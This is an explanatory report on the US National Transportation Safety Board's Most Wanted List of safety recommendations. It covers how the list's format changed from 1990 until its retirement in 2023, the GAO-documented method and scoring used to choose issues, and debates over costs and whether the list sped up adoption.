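# The NTSB Most Wanted List: whether a board with no regulatory power can speed the adoption of its safety recommendations

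## What the NTSB can do, and why it made a list

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates air crashes, train derailments, shipping accidents, pipeline explosions and some road crashes. At the end of an investigation, it states the probable cause and recommends changes to particular organisations to prevent a repeat, but it cannot order them to make those changes. From September 1990, the agency published a Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements, which named the changes it most wanted that had not yet been made. It retired the list at the end of 2023 in favour of more flexible advocacy (NTSB, 2023). Whether such a list can speed up changes that organisations are free to refuse matters for transport and for any other field, including artificial intelligence, where someone proposes a board that investigates failures but does not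 regulate.

### An investigator that does not regulate

Federal accident investigation in the United States began in 1926, when Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate the causes of aircraft crashes. In 1967 Congress created the Department of Transportation and placed the new NTSB inside it for administrative purposes. Congress voted in 1974 to separate the two, effective April 1, 1975. The department regulates the transport system and partly operates it, so an accident may expose a fault in the department's own work. The NTSB's official history quotes Congress's reasoning that no agency can investigate accidents unless it is "totally separate and independent" from every other.

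Five members head the agency. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The Chairman needs a second Senate confirmation and serves three years in that post. The members oversee about 400 people, by the NTSB's current count, which is a small staff for an agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and serious rail, marine and pipeline accidents.

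After a major accident, an NTSB team usually sets out within hours. Under what the NTSB calls the party system, the operator, the manufacturer, the unions and the regulator help gather the facts but not analyze them. The NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2005), a thirtieth-anniversary report, gives two reasons for including them: they bring technical knowledge that a small staff lacks, and people who have seen the evidence are readier to accept the changes that follow. NTSB analysts then draft a report, which typically includes safety recommendations. *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that the board's five members must vote on every report and recommendation before publication.

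The number of recommendations per investigation varies widely by type of transport. According to GAO, between 2014 and 2018 the aviation office launched 992 investigations and issued 283 recommendations, while the office for railroads, pipelines and hazardous materials launched 57 and issued 245. The law gives the aviation staff little choice about what to investigate. The highway staff, who choose their cases, issued 197 recommendations from 77 investigations.

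The NTSB cannot write regulations. That power belongs to bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. The NTSB does not bring enforcement actions over what it finds, and it has no money to pay for improvements. Nor can it work indirectly through the courts, because federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Robert Sumwalt, then Chairman, told reporters in 2019 that "we have no power of our own to act", according to the AASHTO Journal, a publication of the state highway officials' association.

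The NTSB also does not calculate whether a recommendation is worth its cost. It told Congress that the recipient is in the best position to judge the value of the reduction in risk. Investigators can therefore recommend whatever they think is safest, but a recipient who thinks the cost is too high has an obvious reason to refuse.

So the agency relies on its reputation for careful and independent work. In *The National Transportation Safety Board*, Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010) proposed it as a model for handling systemic risk in other industries. They judged its recommendations "remarkably effective" at reducing deaths when regulators and industry adopt them, but the NTSB does not control whether they do.

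### From the letter to the closing

On September 4, 2022, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane pitched nose-down while cruising near Mutiny Bay, Washington, and hit the water. The pilot and all nine passengers died. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the actuator that adjusts the horizontal stabilizer, the small rear wing that controls whether the nose points up or down. Without the ring, a clamp nut had unscrewed in flight, the actuator had come apart, and the pilot had lost control of the aircraft's pitch. The NTSB sent recommendations to the FAA, Canada's transport regulator and the manufacturer, De Havilland Aircraft of Canada. One recommendation to the manufacturer, A-23-6, dealt with inspecting the lock ring.

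A new recommendation automatically receives the status "Open—Await Response". In its guide for recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, stating what the recipient has done or plans to do and by when. It then asks for updates at every milestone, and at least once a year. A recipient may propose a different remedy, and the NTSB decides whether it would achieve the same goal.

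De Havilland Canada rewrote its maintenance manual to make the lock ring a single-use part. Mechanics now install a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the actuator, instead of judging whether the old one can be reused. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the agency was satisfied with the company's response and closed A-23-6 and two companion recommendations on April 15, 2026. The process took about three years and resulted in changes to one company's manual and a notice to operators.

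The main federal statute on the subject, Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, did not require the company to answer. It requires a reply from the Secretary of Transportation, whose department contains the FAA and the other main transport regulators. The Secretary has 90 days to tell the NTSB in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the reply, and since 2024 it has had to do so in a free online database. For recommendations about scheduled airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year on what remains unfinished, what the department has refused, and why it has missed any deadline it set itself.

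The Secretary is still free to accept or refuse a recommendation. A refusal complies with the law if it comes within 90 days and gives reasons.

The NTSB sought a rule requiring child restraints in aircraft for more than two decades without getting one. The student journalism project News21's *"Most Wanted" List Serves as Bully Pulpit* (2010) traces the request back to 1979. Accident investigators had reported babies thrown around cabins because their mothers could not hold on to them in a crash. The NTSB put the issue on its list in 1999, and that December the head of the FAA, Jane Garvey, publicly committed the agency to requiring restraints. The trade paper Defense Daily's *"Most Wanted" list of safety improvements to be part of overall examination* reported that in May 2003 NTSB staff told the Board there was still no such rule. The FAA continued to make clear that it would not force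 the airlines, and the NTSB dropped the request in 2006. Elaine Weinstein, who had run the NTSB's safety advocacy division, told News21 that sometimes "we agree to disagree".

The NTSB tracks all this with sixteen statuses, which it defines in its *Status Explanation*. Several are variants of one another, and the main ones are these.

| Status | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | It has issued the recommendation and has no adequate reply yet |
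| Open—Response Received | A reply has come, but the Board members have not yet approved the staff's evaluation of it |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans something that would comply once complete |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB still hopes to change its mind |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked (variants cover an equivalent alternative, or more than it asked) |
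| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and further argument looks useless, or the target time has run out (a variant covers recipients who never replied) |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the NTSB that the request was mistaken, unnecessary or sent to the wrong body |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have removed the need, for example because the company has gone out of business |
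| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation takes over the substance of the old one |

A closed recommendation has not necessarily been adopted. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from that year's list. Four ended in acceptable action, one in an acceptable alternative and one in more than the NTSB had asked for. Of the other two, one failed and one was replaced by a newer recommendation that was still open.

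The NTSB also decides for itself how to classify a response, and the recipient may disagree. In the 1990s the NTSB urged the FAA to install equipment that would warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft strayed onto a runway in use. By 2003 the FAA had a system running at 28 of 34 airports. The NTSB still marked the response unacceptable and superseded. It now wanted a system at every airport with scheduled passenger service, and it wanted the system to warn pilots directly. Defense Daily reported that NTSB staff had simulated how the FAA's system would have handled a near miss at Seattle, and found that the controller might have had eleven seconds to identify the problem and get the pilots to act.

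The Board can also treat delay as refusal. GAO cites internal NTSB guidance that recipients should generally finish acting on a recommendation within three to five years, or six to ten if a non-urgent recommendation needs a state law, a regulation or something similar. If the Board decides that a recipient could have finished in that time and did not, it closes the recommendation as unacceptable. These are targets rather than strict limits, and the argument over child restraints lasted 27 years.

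### Why the Board singled some out

By 2018 the NTSB had issued about 15,000 recommendations to more than 2,400 recipients, and GAO reported that roughly 1,200 were open at any given time. In March 2005, after a drive to clear old files, fewer than 825 were open. The NTSB noted that the number had not previously been below 1,000 since 1975.

The work is greater than even these totals suggest. A recommendation to the states and territories has 56 recipients, each with its own legislature or agency to persuade. In the 2005 drive the staff reviewed 59 such recommendations, which meant checking what some 2,300 recipients had done. GAO's audit repeats an NTSB figure that 82 percent of recommendations were closed, but if 1,200 out of 15,000 were open, the share closed should have been 92 percent. The NTSB counts a recommendation once when it issues it but counts closures recipient by recipient,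 so the two numbers may not be comparable. The 82 percent may instead have been the acceptance rate, the share of closed recommendations that ended acceptably, which the NTSB had put at above 80 percent in 2005.

A backlog of this size made it hard to tell which recommendations mattered most. The statuses recorded how far a recipient had got but not how many lives were at stake, so a legislator or reporter looking through a thousand open entries could not have learned from them which few to press for. The NTSB, with a staff of about 400 who spent most of their time on other work, could not campaign for everything at once. The NTSB's *Making the Most Wanted List* says the agency started the programme because it had more than 1,100 open recommendations and needed some way to direct its advocacy. Jim Hall, Chairman in the 1990s, said in a release from the NTSB (1999) that every recommendation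 was important, but some had "greater potential to save lives".

The Board adopted the first list in September 1990. The NTSB's *Original "Most Wanted" list of Transportation Safety Improvements* has 18 entries, six of which concern only aviation. Some entries were as broad as "School Bus Safety" or "Human Fatigue and Hours-of-Work". Others were narrow engineering demands, such as fatigue tests on aircraft structures to twice their design lifetime, or valves that shut off a pipeline when the flow is too great. The NTSB came to call such entries issue areas, and one issue area could include many separate recommendations. "Eliminate Distractions", on the 2019–2020 list, covered twelve, from the rules for train dispatchers to a ban on drivers' non-emergency use of portable electronic devices. The format changed several times, but the aim was still to get open recommendations adopted.

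News21 reports that the Board took the idea from the FBI. According to *For Once, Trucking Not in Somebody's Crosshairs*, in the trucking magazine CCJ, the FBI had kept a list of its ten most wanted fugitives since 1950. Most Americans would have known that list, and the NTSB presumably hoped the borrowed name would attract press coverage. That would fit the Board's stated purpose in *Most Wanted Transportation Safety Improvements*, which is to build public awareness of, and support for, steps that prevent accidents. GAO's later account adds Congress and industry to the intended audience.

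Besides publicizing the recommendations on the list, NTSB staff followed them up more intensively to persuade agencies and companies to act quickly, as Hall explained in an NTSB release (1997).

The Board looked for important changes that had stalled and that public or legislative support might get moving again. If it had chosen only by the number of lives saved, News21 points out, road safety would have taken up nearly the whole list. Kitty Higgins, a former Board member, told News21 that the listed issues were in many ways the most challenging ones: "if they were easy to do, the agencies would have done them."

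## How the list changed from 1990 to its end in 2023

The NTSB wanted the list both to attract publicity and to get particular organisations to act on particular recommendations, and these aims call for different formats. Reporters and the public can follow a list of ten broad subjects, but no agency can complete a subject such as human fatigue. Anyone can check whether an agency has carried out a specific recommendation, but few people will read a list of them. Over 33 years the Board moved back and forth between the two formats, usually to fix a problem with the current one.

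### From eighteen issues to ten

At first the Board revised the list every year, usually in May. It removed substance abuse by pilots in 1991 and ground proximity warnings in commuter aircraft in 1992, and it added other issues as accidents exposed new problems. In 1997, for example, the Board added explosive vapour in aircraft fuel tanks, after an explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996. The list still had 18 headings in 1997, according to the NTSB's *Most Wanted List Archive*.

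In May 1998 the Board cut the list from 18 issues to ten. The issues it removed included cargo compartment fires, wake turbulence and small passenger vessels, according to the NTSB's log of changes. The log doesn't include reasons, but 18 issues may have been too many to publicise.

The cut affected the headings more than the recommendations under them. In May 1999 the NTSB renamed "Youth Highway Crashes" as "Child/Youth Safety in Transportation" and added five recommendations to it, so that it covered both licences for teenage drivers and restraints for babies on airliners. The Board also added seven recommendations to the heading on data recorders. In 2000 it restored heavy trucks, which it had removed in 1998, as part of "Commercial Truck and Bus Safety".

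### The 2003 review

By 2002 the Board's leaders were complaining that the list barely changed. Defense Daily reported that Marion Blakey, then Chairman, said she was concerned about its "overall static quality", and Elaine Weinstein asked whether it was "a lean, mean fighting machine or a lumbering bandwagon". Runway incursions and human fatigue had been on the list since 1990.

Recipients had acceptably carried out about 48 percent of some 250 listed recommendations, against 80 percent of all NTSB recommendations. Defense Daily's explanation was that the Board tended to list the recommendations that were hardest and most expensive to carry out. The gap made the programme look less effective, but if that explanation is right, it is weak evidence about whether listing helped.

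Ellen Engleman chaired her first Board meeting on May 6, 2003. The members were supposed to approve a new list, but they voted unanimously to suspend the Most Wanted List while staff spent 30 days evaluating all of the agency's safety advocacy, the NTSB announced. "We want results," Engleman said. Some people outside the agency worried that the Board would abolish the list. An industry source told Defense Daily that without it "one point of pressure on agencies disappears."

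The Board kept the list and changed the campaign around it. In August, NTSB (2003) reported that the Board had told staff to schedule the list's meetings to fit the sessions of Congress and the state legislatures, track how promptly recipients replied, and form advocacy teams with a detailed work plan for each issue area. The announcement omits the acceptance rate and whether the review had found that listing a recommendation made adoption more likely. The Board seems to have blamed weak results on timing and effort and left open whether the list itself worked.

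### Two lists and three colours

In November 2003 the Board split the list between two meetings, one for recommendations to federal agencies and another, the following autumn, for those to states and industry. A single annual meeting had suited neither group very well, because an agency such as the FAA and a state legislature respond to different kinds of pressure at different times of year. The first separate meeting on the states took place on September 14, 2004, according to the NTSB's *Press Releases* index.

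The Board also began to give each federal issue a colour. It defined red as an unacceptable response, yellow as an acceptable response with slow progress, and green as an acceptable response with timely progress. The colours fixed a weakness in the ordinary tracking statuses, which did not separate slow progress from timely progress. "Open—Acceptable Response" could describe an agency that was on schedule or one that was taking years to keep a good promise.

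When the Board reviewed the federal list in November 2004, it kept 12 issues on it and rated five red, seven yellow and none green. The Board downgraded the FAA's response on runway incursions from acceptable to unacceptable after watching a simulation of a near-collision that August between two airliners at Los Angeles. Air traffic control officials had not reported the incident as an operational error, and Engleman, by then Engleman Conners, said this cast doubt on the FAA's claim that incursions were declining.

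Ratings of this kind work best when one agency is responsible for each heading, because a single colour tells the public very little when agencies respond differently. In 2002 a single entry, "Automatic Information Recording Devices", covered aircraft, ships and trains. By the end of 2003 the Board had separate entries for each. A year later, it had removed ships' voyage recorders from the list because it expected an international mandate within weeks, and voice recorders in locomotive cabs because the Federal Railroad Administration had refused to require them. It kept the entry for aircraft recorders, which it rated unacceptable.

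The list grew from 12 headings in 2002 to 18 in 2003 and 21 by 2010. Fatigue, for example, had separate entries for aviation and marine work. Each federal heading still consisted of specific recommendations. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Reviews 'Most Wanted List' of Safety Improvements* (2007) counted 44 of them in 15 federal issue areas, half addressed to the FAA.

According to AIN's *NTSB Updates Most Wanted Safety List* (2010), the Board raised its ratings for runway safety and crew resource management (training crews to work together) from unacceptable to slow progress at its February 2010 review. It lowered the rating for cockpit image recorders from acceptable to unacceptable. It also added oversight of airline pilots' proficiency to the list, because Colgan Air had not known about some of the earlier check rides of the captain in its 2009 crash near Buffalo. Readers could learn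 a good deal from this list about what the FAA had and had not done, but it was much less useful for finding out quickly what the NTSB was worried about.

### Ten themes and no recommendations

In March 2011 the Board voted unanimously to restart the list under new rules. The list then contained 56 recommendations, many of which had been there for years, according to ISHN's *NTSB streamlines its Most Wanted List* (2011). The new rules limited it to ten issue areas and merged the federal and state lists. Members would choose the issues by written vote and announce them at an annual press conference. Four months earlier, Hersman had presented the state issues at a separate event (*Most Wanted List Press Conference*, 2010).

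Chairman Deborah Hersman argued that the list needed "a face lift and procedural streamlining". She especially liked that the Board could now change the list completely every year. This addressed Blakey's 2002 complaint, which the 2003 review had not settled.

The most important change was that the entries became broad issues instead of specific recommendations. The NTSB's *Most Wanted List* page for the new format stated that specific safety recommendations were "no longer on the Most Wanted List" and now served to illustrate what would help with an issue. ISHN reported that the first ten issues, which the five members presented in June 2011, included "Address human fatigue", "Improve general aviation safety" and "Improve motorcycle safety". The NTSB still tracked the underlying recommendations one by one, but the entries on the list were no longer actions that anyone could complete. In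 2009 the Board had wanted to "Restrict Use of Cellular Telephones by Motorcoach Drivers", and it would be clear whether a regulator had done that, whereas it is hard to say what would count as having improved general aviation safety.

NTSB officials told GAO that the issues were meant to attract media attention and make the agency's concerns easy to understand, while the recommendations were what they wanted organisations to act on. Staff wrote the issue titles with the press in mind. They knew that nobody was likely to "eliminate" distractions in two years, but kept the word because the agency's aim was zero deaths.

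Without a fixed set, the number of recommendations on the list also grew, from 56 in early 2011 to 267 in 2019. When staff drafted the 2019 list for the Board, they looked for every open recommendation related to each issue they were proposing. The resulting list had ten headings and included about a fifth of the NTSB's open recommendations.

The Board hoped to produce a fresh list each year, and at first the subjects did change. Six of the ten on the 2013 list had not been on the first list in the new format. But nine of the ten on the 2017–2018 list were carried over from 2016, and the only new one was the safe shipment of hazardous materials. An annual launch makes little sense if the contents hardly change, and from 2017 the Board issued the list every two years. NTSB (2019) explained that the longer cycle gave its advocacy team, their partners and the recipients more time to make progress,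 though two years is still a short time to write a regulation.

### The Focused 46

In the list Sumwalt presented at the National Press Club on February 4, 2019, the NTSB kept its ten broad issues for publicity but also selected 46 of the 267 recommendations behind them. Sumwalt said these 46 "can and should be implemented during these next two years". The Focused 46, as the agency called them, gave the list a deadline and specific tasks, which it had lacked since 2011.

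The deadline was optimistic because 20 of the 46 recommendations asked for regulatory action, and the NTSB's internal guidance allowed six to ten years for most recommendations of that kind. Some had already been open that long, including R-04-007, which dated from 2004. Others needed action from dozens of state legislatures. One called for a drink-driving limit of 0.05 percent blood alcohol or lower, which is a matter of state law. NTSB officials told GAO that they did not expect all 50 states to adopt the same recommendation during the period of one list, and that they would count adoption by a single state as a success. The recommendation would still remain open, so the number of the 46 closed by the end of 2020 would not have reflected some of what the NTSB was hoping for.

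The shortlist of 46 recommendations still improved on a list of themes, because an outsider could look up each one and see what had happened to it. It also showed recipients which requests the NTSB thought were realistic, which the ten headings could not do because they covered 267 recommendations.

### The last list

GAO's March 2020 audit found that the NTSB had explained why each issue was dangerous but not why extra attention to it could bring results within the next two years. GAO asked the agency to document its choices and publish its reasons.

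Part of the problem came from the earlier streamlining. Nicholas Worrell, who ran the NTSB's advocacy division, explained in State Aviation Journal's *Most Wanted List Subject of March NTSB Meeting* that the members had decided every list from 1990 to 2010 at a Board meeting. From 2012 they voted electronically, which saved time and staff effort, but the public no longer saw them deliberate. In 2021 the Board returned to a public meeting, held by webcast because of the pandemic. Before the members adopted the list on April 6, staff explained why each item was included.

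The headings also changed, and the NTSB now described its entries as "the solutions, not the problems". "Recorders" in the 2011 list became "Install Crash-Resistant Recorders and Establish Flight Data Monitoring Programs" in the 2021 list. The 16-word entry on safety management systems (formal programmes for finding and reducing risks) specified which aviation operators should have them. The new headings were closer to tasks an agency could complete, though they made poor headlines. The Board did not apply this approach consistently. For example, the list still included "Eliminate Distracted Driving".

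Positive train control, a long-running entry, left the list because the railroads had finished installing it at the end of 2020, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB Releases 2021-22 'Most Wanted' Safety List* (2021). The system automatically stops a train when its crew misses a signal or goes too fast.

The Board meant the list to last two years, but in December 2022 it extended the list through 2023, according to Progressive Railroading's *NTSB renews 'Most Wanted' safety wish list, including for rail workers*. It also approved a three-year cycle for future lists, again to give regulators and others more time, but it never issued another one.

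### Retirement and what came after

On December 14, 2023, the NTSB announced that it would discontinue the list at the end of the year. Chair Jennifer Homendy explained that the list had served the agency well, "especially in the days before social media", but that the agency's advocacy had to advance. She added that without a formal list, the NTSB could "more nimbly advocate" for its recommendations and for emerging safety issues.

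The first reason is plausible, because in 1990 an agency with a small staff needed an event to get reporters' attention, and by 2023 it could publish a video or a post at any time. The second is weaker, because the Board's internal rules already allowed it to add an emerging issue between lists through a faster version of the usual review. The Board had also recently created much of the rigidity itself by moving from a list it could replace every year to one that would stand for three years. The announcement credited the list with progress on positive train control, fuel tank safety and seat belt laws, among other things, and neither reason was a finding that the list had failed.

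The archive page makes the bigger claim that the list highlighted 422 safety improvements. The headings on all the archived lists add up to 422, so the NTSB appears to have counted an issue again each time it was relisted. The number of different improvements was far smaller. Runway incursions, for example, account for more than twenty of the total.

Some people in the industry regretted the decision. In *Farewell, most-wanted list. Hello, arched eyebrows*, Vaughn (2024), a former California Highway Patrol officer who had become an executive at a trucking services organisation, compared the list to the way his father raised his eyebrows when Vaughn had done a chore badly. He thought the list had been a way to ask regulators whether they had done their best, and that nothing had replaced it. He acknowledged that others had seen the NTSB as an agency that was not responsible for whether its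 requests were practical. His argument is much like that of the industry source who feared in 2003 that a point of pressure would be lost, but his column gives no example of a regulator that acted because of the list.

Nothing has directly replaced the list. The NTSB's *Advocacy* page describes the agency's past achievements and its work with outside partners, but does not rank the recommendations that are still open. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* collects a monthly feature, "Recommendations That Got Results", about recommendations that recipients have already carried out. The feature's older entries seem to date from before the list ended, so it probably began as a companion to the list.

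The feature mostly rewards organisations that have acted, whereas the list put pressure on those that had not. Sometimes the feature does both. In one 2026 entry, the NTSB welcomes an FAA rule that new aircraft must keep the last 25 hours of cockpit audio instead of two, but notes that the rule leaves out thousands of aircraft already in service and repeats its request that the FAA cover them.

The Board also still rates agencies in public, but it now does so after particular accidents rather than once a year across all of transport. In September 2026, it called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). All 33 came from the investigation of the 2025 mid-air collision near Washington. The Board no longer has a regular occasion to publicly rate responses to older recommendations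 that are not tied to a recent disaster. Even so, nobody appears to have publicly proposed bringing the list back.

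## How issues were chosen for the list

In October 2018 Congress ordered the NTSB to publish its method for choosing issues for the list, and ordered GAO to evaluate it. GAO interviewed the Board members and senior staff and read their internal papers for its March 2020 audit, so the 2019–2020 list is the best documented. Staff used a scoring formula to narrow the candidates, but several of the final ten issues were on the list because of the Board members' judgement after the scoring.

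Starting in 2016, an internal Board order called for staff to collect proposals, a panel to review them, and the Board to vote on a list of five to ten issues. Each issue was supposed to compete afresh for every new list, even if it had been on the previous one.

### Fifteen proposals

The proposals came from five offices. Four of them investigate accidents: one for aviation, one for highways, one for marine transport, and one for railroads, pipelines and hazardous materials. The fifth, the Office of Research and Engineering, gives them technical support and carries out safety studies. For earlier lists the offices had sent in their ideas by email. This time the NTSB's communications office met each of them in person, asked for three issues and gave them six criteria to consider:

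- **Data:** figures on deaths, injuries and known benefits.
- **Trends:** a problem that recurs across several accidents.
- **Recommendations:** at least one open recommendation on the issue.
- **Potential risk:** the accidents, deaths and injuries to expect if nothing changes.
- **External support:** how far outside organisations back the recommendations.
- **Likelihood of success:** the chance of closing the recommendations within two years.

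The only compulsory criterion was an open recommendation. Each office decided how to use the other five, and their approaches differed widely, partly because some had much better data than others. The aviation office keeps a database of every US civil aviation accident since 1962, so it began with trends, such as a rise in deaths on commuter and on-demand flights. The marine office investigated only about 50 accidents in 2019. The Coast Guard recorded about 5,000 a year, but its data were private and the marine office had to request them query by query. The marine office relied instead on causes that kept recurring in its own investigations, such as fatigue.

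The offices also disagreed about how difficult an issue should be. Highway staff asked whether listing an issue could bring measurable results within two years. Marine staff looked for the issues on which recipients of recommendations had been hardest to persuade, because Board members campaign personally for listed issues and the marine office wanted their help. Both are reasonable ways to use a publicity campaign.

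After merging proposals that overlapped, the offices agreed on 15 issues to send forward.

### The scoring formula

The directors and deputy directors of the investigating offices then met with other senior staff to score the 15 issues. They used four of the six criteria and left out data and trends, because the communications office wanted the panel to concentrate on questions that needed its expertise. The panel gave each issue a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion, multiplied the scores by fixed weights and added up the results:

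Total = (4 × potential risk) + (2 × likelihood of success) + (2 × external support) + (1 × number of open recommendations)

Total scores could range from 9 to 45, and staff intended to send the Board any issue that scored at least 30. Risk had the largest weight because the agency's goal is to reduce deaths.

GAO's example is crash-resistant fuel systems for helicopters, which are meant to prevent fires after otherwise survivable crashes.

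| Criterion | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential risk | 2 | ×4 | 8 |
| External support | 3 | ×2 | 6 |
| Number of open recommendations | 4 | ×1 | 4 |
| Likelihood of success | 2 | ×2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **22** |

The issue failed by eight points, mostly because of its low score for risk. If the panel had given it a 4 for risk instead of a 2, it would have reached the passing score of 30. An issue with the lowest score for risk could not pass, since full marks on everything else would bring it only to 29, but one with the highest score for risk could pass with 2s on everything else.

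The scores were less objective than they looked. The panel settled each one by consensus and generally relied on the office that knew the subject, often the same office that had proposed the issue. The order of scoring also seems to have mattered. The panel scored "survival factors" first, and aviation staff later felt that issue's score was too low compared with the ones that followed.

Nine of the 15 issues reached 30:

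- shoulder harnesses in general aviation
- flight data monitoring on commuter and on-demand aircraft
- weather preparedness
- speeding
- positive train control
- pedestrian safety
- collision avoidance technology in road vehicles
- distractions
- impairing medical conditions and substances

### From nine issues to ten

The communications office dropped three of the nine before the Board saw them. Pedestrian safety had no open recommendations because the NTSB had not yet published the study that would include them. Congress had already acted on several of the weather recommendations. "Distractions" had been on every list since 2013, and staff believed the agency had done enough advocacy on it.

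Staff then added "survival factors", which the draft narrowed to personal locator beacons. That would have made seven issues, but the draft had eight. Two Board members later asked to combine alcohol and drugs, so staff had apparently split them into separate issues.

Each Board member received a package on the eight issues, with key statistics, the main recommendations and an estimate of how likely advocacy was to succeed. Staff pointed out that a shorter list would leave more resources for each issue and improve the chances of closing recommendations.

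All five members replied with memos asking for changes. Four suggested at least one new issue, and between them the five wanted to modify six of the eight already listed. Three did not consider locator beacons a "top safety improvement". Two argued against including speeding, partly because they doubted that the country wanted to deal with it. Speeding stayed on the final list, according to Mass Transit's *NTSB releases its 2019-2020 Most Wanted List* (2019).

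The NTSB reconsidered helicopter fuel systems at this stage. It had recently investigated a high-profile helicopter crash in which the fuel system was not crash-resistant and fed a fire after the impact. One Board member cited that investigation and asked to add crash-resistant fuel systems to the list. Two other members had proposed "Occupant Protection", and the NTSB put the fuel systems under that heading. The crash thus led the NTSB to list an issue that had scored 22, and GAO mentions no new score.

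Staff asked the office directors whether the members' ideas were feasible and accepted many of them. They added four issues: occupant protection, distractions, fatigue, and the safe shipment of hazardous materials. "Distractions" had passed the scoring, but staff had dropped it, and it returned at the Board's request. Neither fatigue nor hazardous materials was among the nine issues that had reached 30. The Board approved the revised list of ten.

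The scoring formula was mainly a way of organising the staff's discussion, and nobody could have worked out the final list from the scores. There was nothing improper about this, since the final choice belonged to the Board members, who had to campaign for the result.

### Three conflicts

The NTSB never settled whether the list was for likely wins or for the hardest cases. In the formula, likelihood of success and external support had a combined weight of 4, the same as risk. Since external support makes success more likely, the formula gave roughly equal importance to how dangerous a problem was and how easily the NTSB could get it addressed.

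Adding these scores is odd, though. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the Board should multiply the size of a problem by the chance that advocacy will change anything. With addition, an issue could get the lowest score for likelihood of success and still pass with 5 for risk, 3 for external support and 2 for recommendations. The members' reasoning was also mixed. Two thought speeding had too little public backing to be worth listing, yet the Board restored distractions after years of advocacy. The choice of issues also affects how to interpret adoption figures, because a list of hard cases will tend to show poor results even if listing helps.

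A second conflict was between saving the most lives and covering every type of transport. About 39,000 people died in transport accidents in the United States in 2018, about 95 percent of them on the roads, so a list based on deaths alone would have covered little besides road safety. One Board member defended the broader list to GAO, saying that other accidents still affect the travelling public. Covering more types of transport could also help the NTSB reach people who would ignore a list about roads.

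For the 2021 list, the NTSB built this spread into its method by having staff rank issues only against others for the same type of transport. Half of the resulting entries were about roads. The staff slides for the public meeting where the Board adopted the list, *2021–2022 MWL Board Meeting* (2021), put deaths from alcohol-impaired driving at more than 10,000 a year and deaths in fishing accidents at about 40. Each subject got one entry, although fishing shared its entry with passenger vessels. The death rate is also a sensible measure, since far fewer people fish for a living than drive. One Board member made a similar point at the meeting by calling commercial fishing the country's most dangerous occupation, according to The Waterways Journal's *NTSB Unveils ‘Most Wanted’ List Of Safety Improvements*.

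The Chairman and two other members also specifically asked for ten issues, although the Board order allowed as few as five and staff had advised keeping the list short. They were concerned about how the public would see a Most Wanted List without ten entries. The Chairman told GAO that a longer list could also create more and better opportunities for advocacy, which may be true but doesn't seem to explain why the list should have exactly ten issues.

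In 2021 staff proposed exactly ten entries, the most the list could hold, and rail worker safety was not among them. The Board wanted to add it, so the members made room by merging two marine proposals, one on fire detection and extinguishing systems and the other on fishing vessels. In Progressive Railroading's *Most wanted* (2021), Board member Thomas Chapman attributed the addition to a "significant number" of rail workers' deaths over the previous year, including ten since October 2020. The merged marine entry, "Improve Passenger and Fishing Vessel Safety", does not mention fire, although a fire on the passenger vessel *Conception* had killed 34 people in 2019. The Board had told the public that its entries were now solutions, but it gave up a fairly specific one to keep the total at ten.

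### Why the NTSB did not weigh costs

The formula did not measure what a recommendation would cost, and the panel did not compare that cost with the lives a measure might save. Cost could still lower an issue's total indirectly, since an expensive measure is likely to have less outside support and a smaller chance of success.

The 2018 law came close to asking for such a comparison. It required the NTSB's methodology report to describe how far the Board had considered several things:

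- the data it used to estimate the risk behind each recommendation
- how much the recommendation would reduce that risk over time
- how practical that reduction was
- whether there were other ways to achieve it

The report also had to cover earlier investigations and the Board's consultation with others. By the time the law passed, the NTSB had written a methodology report and was reviewing it for release in February 2019. The published version did not show how the agency's process matched what Congress had asked for, which officials blamed on a lack of time. The law did not require a report for later lists, and the NTSB told GAO that it did not plan to write one.

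Officials said that estimating the reduction in risk over time would take a cost-benefit analysis, which the agency does not do because it leaves the recipient of a recommendation to decide what a reduction in risk is worth. This answer is not fully convincing, because an estimate of how many deaths a measure would prevent is only the benefit side of such an analysis and needs no cost figure. The NTSB made a rough estimate of this kind for its 2021 list, when highway staff told the Board that collision-avoidance systems could address about 80 percent of fatal crashes.

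Critics think the NTSB's approach is unfair to the regulators it judges. The National Academies' *Barriers*, a chapter from a late-1990s study of aviation safety, points out that the FAA must complete a cost-benefit analysis before it can turn an NTSB recommendation into a rule. At the time, the Department of Transportation valued each life saved at $2.7 million. The FAA rarely adopted a recommendation unless it could show that the benefits exceeded the costs, while the NTSB had "no similar constraints" on what it asked for. If the FAA refused, it could face harsh public criticism from people who rarely recognised that the two agencies had different duties. The study supported the NTSB's independence but suggested that the agencies set up a joint process to reduce disagreements over important recommendations.

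Recipients of NTSB recommendations made a similar complaint to GAO. The NTSB had recommended breathalyzers for operators on all trains, which the Federal Railroad Administration expected to cost about $80 million to install and $20 million a year to maintain. After comparing costs and benefits, the agency decided not to pursue a rule.

NTSB officials replied that they judge a recommendation by whether it could stop an accident from recurring, not by how easy it is to carry out. They pointed to positive train control, which the agency first recommended in 1970, when the technology was neither available nor feasible. A cost-benefit test at the time would probably have ruled it out. The NTSB expected that someone could develop the technology, and the railroads did install it, though it took 50 years.

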